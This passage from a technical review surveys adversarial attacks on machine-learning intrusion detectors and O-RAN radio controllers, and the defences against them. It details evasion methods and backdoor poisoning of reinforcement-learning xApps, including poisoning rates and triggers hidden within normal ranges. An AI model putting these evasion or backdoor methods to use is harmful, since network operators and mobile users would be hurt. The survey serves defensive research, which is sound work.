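Knowing the features helps the attacker a lot with port scans but much less with the botnet. Han and colleagues prefer to measure how far the detector's output falls, and by that measure, not knowing the features usually hurts the attacker less. But the attacker evades detection only if the output falls below the alarm threshold. For the distributed flood, the output fell by 99.99%, but the detector still caught nearly half the traffic because the original output was so far above the threshold.

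The altered traffic can take much longer to send, a drawback for the intruder that the evasion rates don't measure. Han and colleagues replayed the altered traffic on a testbed to check that it still worked. The Mirai scan, for instance, still found all eight vulnerable devices. But the floods lost bandwidth, which matters because a flood does its damage through its rate. If a flood takes five times as long to send the same packets, its average rate falls to a fifth.

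They also tested six types of model, each with two feature extractors and two kinds of malicious traffic. Evasion rates across the 24 combinations ranged from 18% to 99%. Detectors that used CICFlowMeter's features were usually harder to evade than those that used AfterImage's. Han and colleagues' attack beat an earlier traffic-space attack in every combination, although the earlier attack used the detector's actual output. An attacker with more information should be able to do at least as well, so a better-designed white-box attack could probably exceed these rates.

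This attack changes recorded traffic and replays it later. That works for a scan or a flood, but an intruder whose next packet depends on the victim's reply cannot plan the whole exchange. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes a later attack that changes packets as the attacker sends them. It uses a Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity, to predict the features of the flow so far, and a reinforcement-learning agent then picks the next change. The attack evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2% of the time. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) presents another black-box attack that alters raw traffic to evade detectors for networks of connected devices.

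### Watching the detector's workload

An attacker might probe the detector with slightly altered traffic instead of training a surrogate. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) proposes this for an attacker who never sees the detector's labels. The attacker makes small random changes to packet lengths and timing and records the detector's response time, processor use, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. One statistical test finds abrupt shifts in these measurements, and a second looks for traffic features that predict the shifts. The method selected duration, bytes per second, packets per second and total packets.

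Changing these features reduced the accuracy of a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, from 99.25% to 48%. Its recall, the share of attacks it detects, fell from 97% to 44%. The features resemble those Han and colleagues' attack manipulates, but there is weaker evidence that an intruder could make these changes.

An outsider can measure some delays but normally cannot see the detector's processor or memory. Anyone who can has probably already broken into the machine. The final step also changes features rather than packets. It adds a multiple of each feature's standard deviation to that feature, and the published algorithm then injects the samples into the network without first converting the new values back into packets. Packets per second is total packets divided by duration, so these three features cannot vary independently. A flow of 10 packets in 2 seconds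 has a rate of 5 per second. If it grows to 13 packets in 3 seconds, the rate falls to about 4.3, regardless of what the algorithm adds to the rate.

The fall in accuracy also overstates the evasion. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, dropped from 97% to 48%, so the forest must have raised many more false alarms. An intruder who changes only malicious flows would leave the number of false alarms almost unchanged. If half the flows are malicious and 3% of harmless flows cause an alarm, a recall of 44% would still give a precision of 0.44/(0.44 + 0.03), or about 94%. The experiment therefore probably altered harmless traffic too. The fall in recall is a better measure of evasion, and it is still large.

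### Why tree-based detectors are not safe

Many intrusion detectors use decision trees. Thompson and Suomalainen (2025), in *GAOR*, note that tree-based models generally outperform deep learning on tabular data, which includes flow features. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so its output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. The gradient is zero everywhere else, so it doesn't show FGSM and PGD which way to change the input.

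Suppose a forest of three simple trees classifies the flow from the earlier example. The first tree votes "attack" if the mean packet size is above 450 bytes, the second if the flow has fewer than 12 packets, and the third if it has more than 4 packets per second. The original flow gets three votes for "attack". Increasing the mean by a byte or adding one packet changes no votes, so the attacker learns nothing from such small changes. After the attacker adds 5 packets of 260 bytes, the mean is 420 bytes and the count is 15. The first two trees change their votes, and the forest classifies the flow as harmless by two votes to one.

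An attacker can find such a change without a gradient. Thompson and Suomalainen use a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search like the one Ho and colleagues ran against learned radio links. The algorithm can cross a threshold by chance and then build on the result. The attacker can also compute the change on a surrogate neural network, which has a gradient, and then try it on the trees. Han and colleagues' attack does this indirectly, through the discriminator. It evaded a single decision tree in 31% to 70% of cases, depending on the features and the traffic. It succeeded in only 18% to 37% of cases against an isolation forest, which flags inputs that random splits separate quickly from the rest.

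Even random changes to traffic can evade detection. Alatwi and Morisset describe an experiment that increased the duration and the numbers of bytes and packets by random amounts. A random forest's recall fell from 0.97 to 0.34 and a neural network's fell to 0.31, so the forest was hardly any safer. In another experiment they review, changes to packet rate, payload size and two-way traffic reduced detection of one kind of flood from 100% to 0% for a random forest and two models that don't use trees.

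### Whether real attackers do this

Most of these attacks exist only in papers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics against systems that contain machine learning, and that security teams have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms involving AI, and found no incident, on a deployed network model or any other system, that came from an adversarial example or a gradient calculation.

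Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a working phishing detector that uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest relied on tricks that attackers have used for decades. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams that came first and third relied only on their own expertise. None of this evidence concerns intrusion detectors, but it does show that attackers have easier options than computing gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute them.

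*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published "real-world" attacks, mainly from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and finds that academics carried out some of them without malicious intent. Those cases show that an attack is possible, but they do not show that criminals use it. However, a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that nobody has evaded a detector, because a successful evasion raises no alarm. Even an operator who later discovers the intrusion may not know why the model missed it.

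elShehaby and Matrawy give reasons specific to networks. Intrusion detectors report to the operator's staff and not to the sender, so an outsider cannot query them. An outsider also rarely knows which features the detector uses. An attacker who could read the detector's output could simply try changes until one worked, and would have no need of a gradient. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, add that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice they are parts of larger systems. An intruder who fools the model may still have to get past a firewall or a set of fixed rules.

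These arguments work best against attacks that need the target's gradient. Han and colleagues' attack needs neither the gradient nor any queries, although it assumes the attacker has suitable harmless traffic. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests an attacker could replace gradients with random search, trying nearby changes and keeping the best. But random search requires some feedback, which intrusion detectors usually don't give, though a malware scanner may.

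*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls random changes made without feedback the most practical attack, since they need no knowledge of the model. elShehaby and Matrawy describe a version that adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to some packets and recalculates their checksums. They warn that such changes can also make an attack easier to detect. In Han and colleagues' experiments, randomly spreading packets over time let 63% of the botnet traffic evade Kitsune, but the evasion rate never exceeded about 22% in the other 23 combinations of model, features and traffic.

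elShehaby and Matrawy do not dismiss the threat entirely. They identify random changes, measurements of the detector's workload and surrogate models as possible routes for a real attacker, and say that such attacks could be lethal. But each still has a serious obstacle. In one surrogate attack that they examine, the attacker has half the target's training data, which would be hard to collect by listening to a network.

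### Retraining as an obstacle

Most experiments attack a model that never changes, but an operator may retrain a detector regularly as traffic changes. elShehaby and Matrawy tested whether such retraining alone weakens an attack. They trained two kinds of neural network and a support vector machine on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. They then retrained the models daily on a random mixture of new and earlier data that contained no adversarial examples.

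On the first day, the attacker had full knowledge of each model and changed its input features directly, using FGSM, PGD and another iterative gradient method. Accuracy fell sharply for all three models. When the attacker reused the first day's gradients after one or two days of retraining, accuracy and F1 score, which combines precision and recall, were above 90% again. This is probably because retraining moves the boundary between the classes, so a perturbation aimed at the old boundary does not cross the new one.

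This is good evidence that gradients can go out of date quickly, but it covers three consecutive days of one dataset, whose feature calculations and labels have known errors. If there are no false alarms, an F1 score of 0.9 means a recall of 0.82, so nearly a fifth of attacks could still get through. elShehaby and Matrawy caution that some adversarial examples may keep working after an update, and that an update may make a model vulnerable to inputs it previously classified correctly.

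The result may not apply to attacks that never used the target's gradients. Han and colleagues' attack moves traffic towards features that a surrogate model classifies as harmless, and it worked on several models that the attacker had not seen. Retraining might change the target less than switching to a different type of model does. The retraining experiment included neither such attacks nor tree-based models, so it is unclear how much retraining would help against these attacks.

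Attackers can also update their methods if they can still collect traffic or probe the detector. Retraining on live traffic can turn evasion into poisoning if malicious flows that the detector missed enter the training data labeled as harmless.

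## Attacks through shared data and training in open radio access networks

In a mobile network built on the O-RAN architecture, a measurement passes through a base station, an interface, a database and often several applications before a model uses it. These components may belong to different companies. An attacker can alter the data at any of these points or supply a model that contains a backdoor.

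### From the base station to the xApp and back

In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a small working version of this data path. Their xApp detects whether a jammer is interfering with a phone's transmissions. The near-real-time RIC requests the last 10 milliseconds of I/Q samples over E2, the interface that links it to the base station. A separate program turns the samples into a spectrogram and saves it in a database that the xApps share. The xApp reads the latest spectrogram and decides whether there is a jammer, and the RIC then sends the base station a command. If there is a jammer, the base station switches to a slower modulation and coding scheme that tolerates more interference.

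This loop takes 546 milliseconds, half of which is spent moving 614,400 bytes of samples to the controller. A second version of the xApp instead uses four summary measurements: the signal's strength relative to interference and noise, the data rate, the block error rate, and the modulation and coding scheme in use. These take up 20 bytes, and the loop takes 56 milliseconds. In one common way of dividing up the base station, the controller has to rely on such measurements because the radio unit does the early signal processing and passes on no I/Q samples.

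An attacker can interfere at several points along the path:

- A phone or a jammer can change the radio signal, so that the base station correctly measures a situation the attacker has created.
- A malicious base station can report false measurements. An attacker might also register a fake one with the controller.
- Someone with access to the E2 interface can change a report on its way to the controller.
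- A malicious xApp with write permission can overwrite measurements in the shared database.
- A malicious xApp can also interfere with messages between other applications.

Some tasks involve a chain of applications. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) gives a traffic-steering example in which one xApp collects measurements, another looks for phones with poor service, a third predicts the data speed each phone would get in each nearby cell, a fourth decides whether to move the phone, and a fifth sends the command. A malicious xApp can redirect messages between these applications to an impostor by distributing a false routing table.

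Dayaratne and colleagues consider malicious xApps especially plausible because they cost much less than jammers or fake base stations. They point out that malicious apps get into phone app stores despite security checks. The comparison has limits, since a network operator installs far fewer applications than phone users do and can examine each more closely.

### Editing the stored picture of the spectrum

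The earliest test of this kind examined an xApp that identifies types of interference. Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, trained an image classifier on scalograms, which resemble spectrograms. The base station has a fixed response to each of the classifier's outputs. It lowers the modulation order for a chirp, which sweeps across frequencies, and moves to another channel for a continuous wave, which stays on one frequency. It does nothing if the signal is clean.

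The malicious xApp in this attack changes the stored image before the classifier reads it. The attack assumes full knowledge of the classifier and uses the gradient methods FGSM and PGD. The classifier was 98.5% accurate on real recordings with four classes, and both methods reduced this sharply. On simulated signals with three classes, its accuracy fell from 99.9% to zero under PGD with a budget of 0.04, which lets each pixel change by at most 4%. FGSM was less effective, and even with a large budget it only reduced the classifier to random guessing.

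The wrong remedy can do harm even when there is no interference. Under attack, the classifier often reported a chirp, and the base station lowered the modulation order. A needless switch from 256-QAM to 32-QAM would cut the data rate by three eighths, because each symbol would carry 5 bits instead of 8. Sapavath and colleagues plotted clear losses in network capacity, particularly under PGD.

These losses come from a 5G network simulated in MATLAB. The real recordings did not indicate how strong the interference was, so they could not show the effect on a network. A simple web server stood in for the shared database. The attacker also needs to know the model's parameters and have permission to overwrite its input. PGD's success is unsurprising with that much access, and the experiment mainly shows how a wrong label leads to a wrong command.

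Chiejina and colleagues repeated the attack with real radio transmissions and a working database. They used a convolutional network for the spectrograms and a much smaller network for the summary measurements. At a budget of 0.1, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% on spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% on measurements. Longer inputs are generally easier to attack, and a spectrogram has 16,384 pixels, while the smaller network's input has only 60 numbers (four measurements at 15 points in time).

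The stated aim of the attack was to make the xApp miss the jammer. Half the spectrograms in the dataset were clean, so an xApp that always reported "no jammer" would still be right about half of them. An accuracy of zero therefore means that the attack also caused false alarms on clean signals, or that the test left those signals out. This result measures how easily the model can be fooled, but overstates what this attacker needs to do.

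The network test is more informative about harm. A phone sent data for 180 seconds, and a strong jammer transmitted during the second half. Under attack, the base station failed to respond properly to the jammer, so throughput fell and block errors rose. Chiejina and colleagues plotted these changes but did not summarise them in numbers. The attacker needs both a jammer and a malicious xApp to cause this damage, but only the xApp to cause false alarms.

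FGSM degraded the network's performance slightly more than PGD, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. Chiejina and colleagues attribute this to the extra time that PGD's five gradient steps take. An attacker has to finish changing the newest record before the other xApp reads it. The classifier needs 44 milliseconds per spectrogram, so five gradient steps would probably take over 200 milliseconds on similar hardware. Fast control loops may therefore limit an attacker to simple perturbations, or to universal ones prepared in advance.

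### A cell that exaggerates its own service

The attacker in *Rogue Cell* operates one cell in a network shared by several operators and earns money for each phone it serves. The controller predicts the quality of service that a phone would get in each nearby cell and moves the phone accordingly. Without needing access to the controller, the attacker reports false measurements about its own cell so that the controller overestimates the quality of service there.

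The attacker knows which steering method the network uses and trains a surrogate of its predictor. An algorithm then searches for small changes to the measurements that raise the surrogate's prediction to a higher category, for example from "average" to "good". The cell reports the altered values, and the controller stores them like any others.

The predictor is a vector autoregression, which forecasts each quantity as a weighted sum of recent values, so the attack doesn't rely on anything specific to neural networks. A cell that reports better values will tend to get a better forecast from almost any sensible model, and the search mainly helps it find a small falsification that is still large enough to work. Since the predictor also fits its weights to reported values, false reports can alter both the model and its input.

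The test combined a simulated network of six cells and 50 phones with real O-RAN controller software. The malicious cell served 10.61 phones on average, compared with 4.27 when it reported honestly, an increase of 148%. (The paper's abstract gives the increase as 248.5%, which is actually the ratio of the two numbers.) When two cells sent false reports, the number of phones served by an honest neighbour fell by about half, from 14.34 to 7.23.

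| Study | Attacker's access | Target | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapavath and colleagues | Can overwrite the database, knows the model | Interference classifier | Lower capacity in a simulation |
| Chiejina and colleagues | Can overwrite the database, knows the model | Two jammer detectors | Lower throughput and more block errors over the air |
| *Rogue Cell* | Reports its own measurements, trains a surrogate | Predictor of service quality | 2.5 times as many phones in a simulation; throughput not measured |

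*Rogue Cell* also presents a detector for false reports. One neural network compresses each cell's recent reports into a summary. A second network tries to reconstruct the reports from this summary and the average summary of the other cells. If the reconstruction is poor, the detector marks the cell as untrusted. In the test, it caught all the false reports, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct. When it evaluated several consecutive reports together, it raised no false alarms.

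A much simpler isolation forest also caught all the false reports, but nearly half its alarms were false. Detecting the false reports was evidently easy, and the hard part was to avoid flagging honest cells. An attacker who knew about the detector could falsify reports by smaller amounts and settle for fewer extra phones, but the test did not include such an adaptive attack.

Even an outsider with only a radio can influence a controller. *Rogue Cell* cites an experiment on a reinforcement-learning model that assigns phones to cells. Altering the phones' measurements with PGD reduced coverage by up to 50%, and jamming reduced it by up to 25%. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) describes a jammer that attacks a network divided into slices, which are shares of the network reserved for different services. The jammer listens to transmissions to estimate how much spectrum is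 free, learns the scheduling patterns with a surrogate, and chooses when to transmit within a power budget. The jamming causes the network to break its service guarantees. It also lowers the rewards from which the network's model learns, so a model that keeps training in operation can learn the wrong behavior.

### Backdoors in models that learn from rewards

A reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of the network and learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. To plant a backdoor, an attacker inserts a trigger into some of the training observations and changes the rewards so that one action brings the highest reward when the trigger is present.

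In *How to Poison an xApp*, Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in an agent that divides a base station's spectrum among three slices. The agent chooses among 21 ways to divide 50 resource blocks, and its reward depends on how much of the requested spectrum each slice gets. The backdoor makes the agent give the mobile broadband slice only three blocks, the minimum. The attacker controls the whole training process, as a vendor who sells a finished xApp would. Lacava and colleagues think an attacker who can only tamper with live training data is less likely, because O-RAN requires offline training before deployment.

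They compared two existing attacks. TrojDRL changes the reward by a fixed amount whenever it inserts the trigger. SleeperNets waits until a training episode is over and uses the rewards that followed each action to decide how large the change should be. The table gives the success rate, which is how often the trigger produces the chosen action:

| Share of observations the attacker tries to poison | TrojDRL | SleeperNets |
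|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 1% | 0.3–0.5% | 90–91% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 91–92% |
| 25% | 0.3–0.4% | 1–2% |

SleeperNets needs to poison only about 1% of the observations but fails if it poisons a quarter of them, and the cause is unclear. Lacava and colleagues suggest that the agent may learn to ignore the altered measurements because they no longer fit the rewards. They also suggest it may start to choose the target action all the time, which would make it perform too poorly to deploy. The second explanation fits the table badly, since such an agent would also choose the target action when triggered.

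Two triggers worked about equally well. One used impossible values, such as a data rate of −2, which a simple range check would reject. The other set the number of connected phones to 19 and the power headroom, which indicates how much more power a phone could use, to 15. The training data contained phone counts from 1 to 20, but never 19, and power headrooms of only 0 and 31. Both trigger values fall within these ranges, so a range check would accept them.

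Lacava and colleagues then ran the backdoored xApp on Colosseum, a large emulator in which real radios communicate through artificial channels. One phone was downloading data over the broadband slice. The xApp gave the slice about 30 blocks until the attack began, and then usually only three. The phone's throughput fell by 87% on average, roughly in proportion to the cut in spectrum, and recovered briefly whenever the trigger failed. This is strong evidence that the backdoor works in a live control loop, although the 87% drop was measured on one phone rather than across a whole network.

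The attacker has to get the trigger into the agent's input. Lacava and colleagues consider doing this by altering either reports on the E2 interface or records in the shared database. A vendor who has sold the xApp therefore still needs some access to the operator's data, or an accomplice who has it.

### Removing a trigger from the measurements

An operator who buys a finished xApp may be unable to inspect or retrain its model. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) therefore filters the measurements before they reach the model. Each input contains eight measurements at 20 points in time, or 160 numbers. These numbers are strongly related, so normal inputs lie close to a subspace with far fewer than 160 dimensions. For instance, when the signal weakens, the data rate usually falls and errors increase.

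The defender first records the network's behaviour while it is known to be free of triggers. A singular value decomposition of these recordings finds the directions in which normal inputs vary most, and the defender keeps the top 20 as the columns of a matrix U. If μ is the average normal input, the filter replaces each new input s with

$$\hat s=\mu+UU^{\mathsf T}(s-\mu),\qquad \rho=\lVert s-\hat s\rVert_2$$

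The filter keeps the part of the input that lies in the normal subspace and discards the rest. It raises an alarm if the length of the discarded part, ρ, exceeds the 99th percentile for clean inputs.

In a simple example, two measurements normally rise and fall together, so all clean inputs have the form (a, a). If a trigger changes (1, 1) to (2, 0), the filter replaces both numbers with their average and recovers (1, 1). The discarded part, (1, −1), has a length of 1.41, which reveals the trigger. But if the trigger changes (1, 1) to (−1, −1), the input still has the normal form, so the filter leaves the trigger in place and ρ is zero.

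Uddin and colleagues tested four backdoor attacks, including TrojDRL and SleeperNets, on data recorded on Colosseum. The agent chose between a normal action and a harmful one. When the trigger lay entirely outside the normal subspace, the filter restored all the reward lost to the attack. The detector's AUROC, the probability that a triggered input gets a higher score than a clean one, was between 0.98 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. However, they had removed the part of each trigger that lay inside the subspace before this test, so the filter would remove the rest almost by definition.

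They also tested triggers without this restriction, which lowered the reported data rates and raised the reported errors. They compared the filter with an autoencoder trained on normal inputs, which is not limited to flat subspaces:

| Attack | Part of the trigger outside the normal subspace | Reward restored by the filter | Reward restored by the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
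| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The filter failed against three of the four attacks, and for those attacks the detector was little better than chance. The percentages in the second column compare lengths, so even a trigger that lies mostly outside the subspace can have a large enough component inside it to activate the backdoor. The attacker can probably choose such a trigger, because networks of the same type have similar normal measurements.

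The trigger that Lacava and colleagues hid within the normal range would probably also get through. A power headroom of 15 lies between the normal values 0 and 31. If a flat subspace contains two otherwise identical inputs with those values, it also contains every input on the line between them.

The autoencoder did much better, but the experiment cannot show whether either method keeps the information an agent needs. The normal action was always the right one, so the agent could earn the full reward without looking at the measurements. Replacing every input with the same average input would probably also have restored the reward. The filter's results support this, since it still restored 100% when Uddin and colleagues calculated the subspace from only eight clean inputs, which can define at most seven directions. An agent that has to choose among 21 ways to divide spectrum would be a harder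 test, because it needs accurate measurements to choose well.

The defence also depends on trustworthy recordings. When a tenth of the recordings contained triggers, the filter learned to treat BadRL's trigger as normal, and the share of reward it restored fell from 99.9% to zero. At its threshold, the alarm also flags about 1% of clean inputs, which means 36 false alarms an hour for an xApp that acts once a second and 3,600 for one that acts every 10 milliseconds. An operator would need to combine many readings before responding.

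*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) defends a trained agent using Monte Carlo planning, which simulates many possible sequences of actions and compares their outcomes.

### What authentication and access control can block

The attacks on stored data assume that any xApp can overwrite the measurements another xApp relies on, which was realistic in 2024. Dayaratne and colleagues cite a study in which the security working group of the O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the specifications, noted that the controller's databases lacked authentication or authorisation. They also cite a demonstration that the software managing E2 connections used unencrypted HTTP, so an attacker could read and alter its messages. The standards were still developing, and newer controllers may be better protected.

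Authentication establishes who sent a message, and authorisation determines what that sender may do. Together they would block some of the routes described above but not others:

| Route | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Altering reports on the E2 interface | Encrypted and authenticated connections | Blocks outsiders |
| Overwriting stored measurements | Write permission only for the program that collects them | Blocks other xApps |
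| Sending false routing tables | Authentication of the sender | Blocks the redirection |
| Reporting false measurements from a genuine cell | Authentication of the cell | No effect, since the cell is authorised to report |
| Jamming or manipulating the radio signal | Authentication of the base station | No effect, since the base station reports what it measured |
| Selling an xApp with a backdoor | Digital signature from the vendor | Identifies the vendor but does not reveal the backdoor |

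Restricting write access to the database would have stopped the attacks by Sapavath et al. and Chiejina et al. A jammer detector needs to read spectrograms, but no other xApp needs to change them. A malicious xApp with read-only access could still collect data to train a surrogate, but it would need another way to deliver the perturbation.

Permission to send commands matters just as much. The malicious xApp that Dayaratne and colleagues describe can itself issue control signals to base stations, so it could order the wrong modulation directly, without deceiving another model. Altering the data is mainly useful when the xApp cannot send commands or when the attacker wants another application to be blamed.

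Access control would also make a backdoor harder to activate, because it protects both routes that Lacava and colleagues consider for delivering the trigger. But a vendor could choose a trigger that occurs in the radio network itself. For example, a group of people could connect exactly 19 phones to a cell, and the base station would report the number correctly. Access control would not prevent this, because nobody would have altered the data.

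The operator can still check the agent's decisions. On Colosseum, the backdoored xApp gave three resource blocks to a slice that had been using about 30. The trigger changed only the number of phones and the power headroom, so the slice's demand figures were still correct. A fixed rule that guarantees each slice a reasonable share of what it requests would probably have prevented most of the damage, even if nobody had found the backdoor.

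## Defences that work without explanations

An operator who can't keep an attacker's changes out of a model's input can try to make the model less sensitive to them, by training it differently or by processing the input first. These defences don't require anyone to know why the model gave a particular output. A defence based on explanations therefore has to work better than they do to be worth the extra effort.

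### Training on adversarial examples

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small on the recorded inputs. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small on the worst version of each input that an attacker could produce:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is an evasion attack. Engineers can't compute this maximum exactly, so they run FGSM or PGD against the current model, train on the results with their correct labels, and repeat the attack as the parameters change. They usually include some clean examples in training too. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the clean and adversarial examples equal weight in the loss.

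Training for the worst case tends to lower accuracy on clean signals. If a 16-QAM signal and a 64-QAM signal are close enough, an attacker can turn both into the same third signal, which no classifier can label correctly in both cases. The training trades some accuracy on the clean signals in such pairs for robustness to these attacks.

Liu and colleagues used adversarial training as the baseline for their own defence of a classifier with 24 modulation schemes. The improvements they report imply that the adversarially trained classifier was about 63.5% accurate on clean signals. With the gentlest version of their defence instead, the classifier was 80.4% accurate, so adversarial training apparently lowered accuracy by at least 17 percentage points. Under PGD, the adversarially trained classifier was at most 35% accurate at the lowest strength tested and at most 31% at the highest, compared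 with about 4% for guessing.

The most common criticism of adversarial training is that it fails against attacks unlike those used in training, but results from Liu and colleagues are only weak evidence that unfamiliar attacks did more harm. After they trained on PGD, accuracy fell to 30% under DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest estimated class boundary, and to 32% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. These figures are close to those for PGD itself, and Liu and colleagues list no limit on perturbation size for DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner.

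Other studies support the criticism better. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025), which proposes SHAP-guided fine-tuning, finds that adversarial training does relatively well when the attack matches the one used in training. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that adversarial training helped against weak perturbations but not against stronger ones. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* tries to broaden the protection by training on several attacks computed on several substitute models. This may help against transferred attacks, but an attacker who knows the target model can compute stronger examples.

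Results for Wi-Fi sensing look more encouraging, but the defence had little room to improve accuracy. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, models that identify people were trained on perturbations with 1% of the signal's power and stayed almost perfectly accurate against perturbations with 10%. Without any defence, attacks at 10% had succeeded only 11.4% of the time on one dataset and 1.4% on the other.

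Adversarial training also works for decision trees, if the adversarial examples come from a search that needs no gradient. Thompson and Suomalainen trained tree-based intrusion detectors on examples from a genetic algorithm and found that the added robustness reduced detection accuracy.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the majority. If f is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier g is

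$$g(x)=\underset{c}{\arg\max}\;\Pr\bigl[f(x+\eta)=c\bigr],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each input number. An adversarial example often depends on a precise combination of small changes, which the noise disrupts.

*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks* gives an example with 20 copies of a 64-QAM signal that an attacker had disguised as 16-QAM. The classifier labelled 14 copies 64-QAM and 6 copies 16-QAM. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 11.5% of the time, which is above the 5% limit for 95% confidence, so the smoothed classifier abstained. For another 64-QAM signal, disguised as 8-PSK, the classifier labelled all 20 copies correctly. Abstaining avoids a wrong label but leaves the receiver without one, which may be enough for a jammer.

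The classifier must handle the added noise, so engineers normally train it on noisy copies of the training data as well. Kim and colleagues found that training with a little noise improved accuracy at every perturbation power they tested, but too much noise reduced it.

Unlike adversarial training, smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let p_A be the probability that the noisy classifier outputs the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's output cannot change if the perturbation's L2 norm is below

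$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Bigr)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. R is the certified radius. In the worst case p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the top label wins 99% of the time, for example, R is 2.33σ. The receiver can only estimate the probabilities from a sample, so it uses a cautious lower bound for p_A and an upper bound for p_B. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies and accept a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong.

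### What the certificate means in power

A radio perturbation's squared L2 norm is its energy, so R² is a limit on the energy that arrives at the receiver. Rearranging the earlier conversion between norm and PNR gives the strongest perturbation that the certificate covers:

$$\mathrm{PNR}_{\max}=\frac{R^2\,(\mathrm{SNR}+1)}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}$$

Below this power, the attacker's knowledge of the model, the channel or the timing doesn't matter. But the receiver can't control how much power arrives. Doubling R allows four times the power, and in free space an attacker can offset this by halving its distance to the receiver.

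The certified perturbation is also much weaker than the noise that the defender adds. For an input of n numbers, that noise has an average energy of nσ², so

$$\frac{R^2}{n\sigma^2}=\frac{\bigl[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\bigr]^2}{n}$$

Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the receiver can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.9993, which gives R = 3.2σ. A typical modulation classifier has 256 inputs, so the certificate covers perturbations with at most 3.2²/256, or 4%, of the added noise's power. To certify a signal against a perturbation as strong as the background noise, the defender would have to add noise with 25 times the background's power. This would lower an SNR of 10 dB to about −4 dB, where modulation is hard to recognise. The smoothed classifier may well withstand stronger perturbations in practice, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

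Zhang, Zhong and colleagues try to improve this trade-off with a low-pass filter. In RML2016.10a, clean signals have most of their energy at low frequencies, while FGSM and PGD perturbations are spread across a wider range of frequencies. If the filter comes after the added noise, it counts as part of the classifier and the formula for R still applies. The combined defence raised accuracy by an average of 19% under FGSM and 18% under PGD.

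The filter doesn't suit every modulation scheme. It weakened perturbations of BPSK signals by 3.8 dB and the signals by only 1.8 dB. For single-sideband amplitude modulation, it weakened the perturbation by 3.0 dB and the signal by 9.8 dB. An attacker who knew about the filter could also put all the perturbation's power into frequencies that pass through it. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues don't describe testing this attack. The certificate would still hold, but the filter might no longer improve accuracy.

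### Certifying an intrusion detector

A network intruder controls only some of the features that a detector uses. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) therefore adds noise only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes and header flags. The detectors are language models with about 8 billion parameters that take the features as text input. One of them abstained on 68% of flows when noise was added to every feature, but on only 8% when it was added just to the controllable ones.

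The detectors also needed training on noisy examples. On two datasets, this training raised the share of flows classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.05 from between 14% and 57% to between 68% and 100%. On a third dataset, the results were useful only after training with more noisy copies.

An attacker who can change each of the 14 controllable features by 0.05 of its full range can produce a perturbation with a norm of up to 0.05 × √14 ≈ 0.19, well beyond a radius of 0.05. Li's detectors certified between 55% and 100% of flows on the first two datasets at the larger radius.

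However, the certificate holds only if the features it does not cover stay the same. Adding packets also changes a flow's timing features, and for one dataset Li leaves some of these out of the certified set. An intruder who changes real packets can therefore fall outside the guarantee, even if the covered features change only slightly. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences in general, likewise argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

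### Softer labels and rejection

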